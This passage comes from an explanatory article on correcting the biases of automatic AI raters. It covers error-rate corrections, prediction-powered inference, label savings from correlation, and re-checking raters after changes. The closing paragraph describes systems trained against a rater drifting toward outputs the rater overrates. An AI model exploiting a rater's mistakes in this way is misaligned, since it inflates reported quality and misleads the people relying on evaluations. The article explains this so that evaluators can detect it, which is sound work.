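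The 40 clips can still support a different correction. Listeners confirmed all 20 of Gemini's gibberish labels and rejected 4 of its 20 normal ones. If Gemini labelled 10% of real clips as gibberish, the corrected share of gibberish would be 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 28%, assuming the checked clips were typical of each label. Gemini would agree with listeners on 82% of clips but detect only 36% of the gibberish, compared with 83% in the balanced sample. The 20% error rate for normal labels is based on only 20 clips, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%.

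### Corrections with ties

With ties, the team needs the rater's full table of mistakes. The 200 pairs used earlier to explain kappa give these rates:

| | Rater: win | Rater: loss | Rater: tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: win | 84.4% | 11.1% | 4.4% |
| People: loss | 17.1% | 78.6% | 4.3% |
| People: tie | 50.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |

Suppose that on new pairs this rater reports 50% wins, 43% losses and 7% ties. If *w*, *l* and *t* are the shares people would give, each column of the table supplies one equation:

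0.844*w* + 0.171*l* + 0.500*t* = 0.50

0.111*w* + 0.786*l* + 0.350*t* = 0.43

0.044*w* + 0.043*l* + 0.150*t* = 0.07

The solution is 36.7% wins, 38.5% losses and 24.8% ties. The new model was seven points ahead in the rater's results and is two points behind after the correction. This change is partly due to the rater's bias on tied pairs, described earlier.

However, this rater is too poor at recognising ties for that result to be reliable. If it had reported 6% ties and 44% losses, the corrected share of ties would have dropped from 25% to 15%. The 15% in the table also comes from only 6 ties out of 40. A team that mainly wants to know which model is ahead can avoid the problem by counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then applying the next method to the averages.

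### Prediction-powered inference

The error-rate correction uses the human labels only to learn how the rater errs. It ignores how many of those labels were wins, which is useful information if the pairs are a random sample. Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, uses both. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to comparing two systems by their scores. With made-up numbers on a 5-point scale, it works like this:

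1. The rater scores both systems' responses to 2,000 prompts. System A leads by 0.40 points on average.
2. People score both systems' responses to another 200 prompts, drawn at random from the same source. Here A leads by 0.30.
3. The rater scores the responses to those 200 prompts too, and gives A a lead of 0.50.
4. The rater has overstated A's lead by 0.20 on the prompts where the team can check it. Subtracting this from 0.40 leaves a corrected lead of 0.20.

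The same calculation can start from the human result:

corrected lead = 0.30 + *λ*(0.40 − 0.50)

By the rater's scores, the 200 labelled prompts suited A unusually well, so the human lead of 0.30 is probably a little high. The weight *λ* determines how far to adjust it. A weight of 1 gives the 0.20 above, and a weight of 0 leaves the lead at 0.30. Because both sets of prompts come from the same source, the term in brackets averages zero over many repetitions. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the rater is badly biased.

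The best weight depends on how closely the rater's differences follow the human ones. If *L* is the number of labelled prompts and *U* the number of unlabelled ones,

*λ* = cov(human difference, rater difference) / ((1 + *L*/*U*) × var(rater difference))

If both sets of differences have the same spread and correlate at 0.5, the weight is 0.5 / 1.1 = 0.45 and the corrected lead is 0.255.

For the earlier win rate, the correlation between the rater's verdicts and people's is 0.60. Combining 200 human labels on randomly chosen items with 2,000 further verdicts from the rater gives a margin of error of 5.6 points, compared with 6.8 for the human labels alone and 9.7 for the error-rate correction.

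### The squared-correlation rule

A short derivation shows how many human labels a rater can save. Let *V* be the variance of the human differences, *F* the variance of the rater's differences and *C* their covariance. Human labels alone give an estimate with variance *V*/*L*. When unlabelled prompts are plentiful, the prediction-powered estimate has variance

(*V* − 2*λC* + *λ*²*F*) / *L*

This is smallest when *λ* = *C*/*F*, where it equals (*V* − *C*²/*F*)/*L*. Since the squared correlation *ρ*² is *C*²/(*VF*), the result is *V*(1 − *ρ*²)/*L*. To match it without the rater, a team would need *L*/(1 − *ρ*²) labels, so the share of labels saved is *ρ*²:

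| Correlation of differences | Labels saved | Labels that do the work of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 91 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 51 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 19 |

With fewer unlabelled prompts, the saving is multiplied by *U*/(*L* + *U*), where *L* is the number of labelled prompts and *U* is the number of unlabelled prompts. At a correlation of 0.7, with 200 labelled and 800 unlabelled prompts, the saving is 39%.

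The relevant correlation is between score differences, and it is usually lower than the correlation between the scores themselves. In Gao and colleagues' Czech-to-Ukrainian data, automatic measures correlated with human scores at 0.43 on average within a single system, but at only 0.25 for the difference between two systems. On two sets of translations from 2022, using the best measures saved 15.5% and 13.5% of the human labels, while using BLEU saved about 1%. Those measures are old, but the results are a reason not to assume a correlation of 0.7.

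The rater that saves the most labels may not be the best at ranking systems. On the English-to-German translations, COMET-20 had the highest soft pairwise accuracy but would have saved only 9% of the labels. The measure that would have saved the most labels ranked sixth in soft pairwise accuracy.

Gao and colleagues tested the method by repeatedly hiding most of the human scores in six translation datasets. With GEMBA, a rater based on a language model, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human labels alone.

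The method needs more than a handful of labels, because the team also has to estimate the weight from them. In simulations with 20 labelled prompts and two equally good systems, a standard test that should give false alarms 5% of the time did so up to 12.3% of the time. A permutation test stayed close to 5%. People should also score both systems on the same prompts, since using different prompts raised the average variance by 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

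### Whether a better correlation is worth the work

A team can use the rule to estimate how much human rating time a better automatic rater would save. Suppose a comparison would take 400 human labels without the automatic rater. At a correlation of 0.5 it takes 300, and at 0.6 it takes 256. If each label takes five minutes, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 saves less than four hours of rating per comparison. That wouldn't justify spending a week rewriting the rater's prompt for a team that runs one such comparison a year, but a team that runs one every week would save about 190 hours a year.

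The same improvement saves more human labels when the rater is already good. Going from 0.3 to 0.4 saves another 7 labels in every 100, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 saves another 17.

Noise in the human scores limits how many labels an automatic rater can save. As an earlier section showed, the correlation can't exceed the square root of the reliability of the human scores, so the share of labels saved can't exceed the reliability. If the human differences have a reliability of 0.33, even a perfect rater saves only a third of the labels. In that case, a clearer rubric for the human raters may help more than a better prompt for the model.

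### Reusing error rates for another system

A rater's error rates can differ between systems, so measuring them once to save money on human labels and applying them to every system can give the wrong corrected win rate. Suppose the rater in the first example labels 35% of the new model's losses as wins, instead of 25%. The corrected win rate is then (0.60 − 0.35) / (0.85 − 0.35) = 50%, and the new model no longer has an advantage.

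Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case with real data. Two raters judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the rater, the methods gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
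|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made an already wrong estimate worse. The rater was hardly better than chance on Gemma's answers, accepting correct ones only 9 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, compared with 38 points for Qwen's. Prediction-powered inference identified the right winner, but its interval did not include the true lead, perhaps because the labelled questions weren't typical of the rest.

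Fiedler recommends measuring that gap for each system and comparing the gaps before using the same error rates for both. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing error rates, but sharing them can still mislead when the difference looks small. On mathematics questions, the rater's gaps for the two models weren't significantly different, yet shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically equal.

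### Combining several raters

An earlier approach treats the unknown error rates as probability distributions. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) propose two versions in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*. Bayesian Win-Rate Sampling draws a plausible value for the reported win rate and for each error rate, puts them into the correction formula, and repeats this 10,000 times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty in the corrected win rate. Bayesian Dawid-Skene uses verdicts from several raters to estimate their error rates and the true win rate together.

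Both versions made the estimated win rates more accurate across six datasets of stories, summaries and responses to instructions. Many of the tests used GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are now obsolete, and in three of the datasets the two competing systems were simulated. The Dawid-Skene version can run without human labels, but it then assumes that the raters' mistakes are independent. The nine models in Kohli's study made many of the same mistakes, and without human labels the method could treat those mistakes as correct judgements.

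Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, use weak raters differently. Their aim is to show which model people prefer on a particular prompt or kind of prompt, where human labels are especially scarce. They describe each model by a few hidden skills, each prompt by how much it demands of each skill, and each rater by how much weight it gives them. A model's quality on a prompt, in one rater's view, is

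skill 1 × demand 1 × weight 1 + skill 2 × demand 2 × weight 2 + …

The program first estimates the skills, the demands and the automatic raters' weights from many automatic scores. It then freezes the skills and demands and uses the human labels only to estimate the weights people give each skill and the cut-offs between their grades. With five skills, it learns five weights instead of a separate quality for every model on every prompt.

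With as little as 10% of the human annotations, the method recovered human rankings of models by category and found significant differences on single prompts. It also predicted the average scores of models for which it had seen no human labels. But 10% of a large benchmark can be a lot of labels, and if people care about something that none of the automatic raters detect, no set of weights can recover it. The simpler confidence intervals also ignore the uncertainty from the first stage, so Maia Polo and colleagues provide a bootstrap that accounts for it.

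### When to measure the error again

A new rater model needs a new check, even if it comes from the same family and uses the same prompt. Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, had three people at the software company Salesforce score 209 recorded conversations with a customer-support agent on eight dimensions, from 1 to 5. Three Gemini models then scored the same recordings. Two of the dimensions show how much a replacement can change:

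| Rater | Audio clarity: rank correlation | Audio clarity: within one point | Speaking rate: rank correlation | Speaking rate: within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25 | 89.0% | 0.10 | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.21 | 82.3% | 0.20 | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.20 | 34.9% | 0.21 | 37.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked the conversations about as well as the original model, but its average for audio clarity was 2.81 while people's was 4.33. Its average was also 1.44 points too low on speaking rate and at least 0.80 too low on three other dimensions. If a team with a pass mark of 4 had switched to it, their voice agent would have started failing without any change in the agent. Checking rank correlation alone would not have revealed this problem. The correlations were low for every model, so even the original model didn't rank the conversations very well.

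This check needs no new human labels, because the team runs the new rater on items that people have already scored and recalculates the error. The team should also repeat the check after changing the rater's prompt.

New kinds of output, such as text in a new language, on a new subject or from a much stronger model, need new human labels because the rater's agreement with humans on one kind of text may not carry over to another. Without them, prediction-powered inference also loses its guarantee, since the labelled items are no longer a random sample of what the rater is judging.

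The risk is greatest when developers train a system to score well with the rater. Training then rewards the rater's mistakes too, so the outputs shift towards those that it overrates. Suppose training raises the reported win rate in the first example from 60% to 75%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 83%. But if the rater now labels 60% of the losses as wins, up from 25%, the true win rate is (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.85 − 0.60) = 60%, hardly better than before training. The team therefore needs fresh human labels on the system's outputs after each round of training against the rater.
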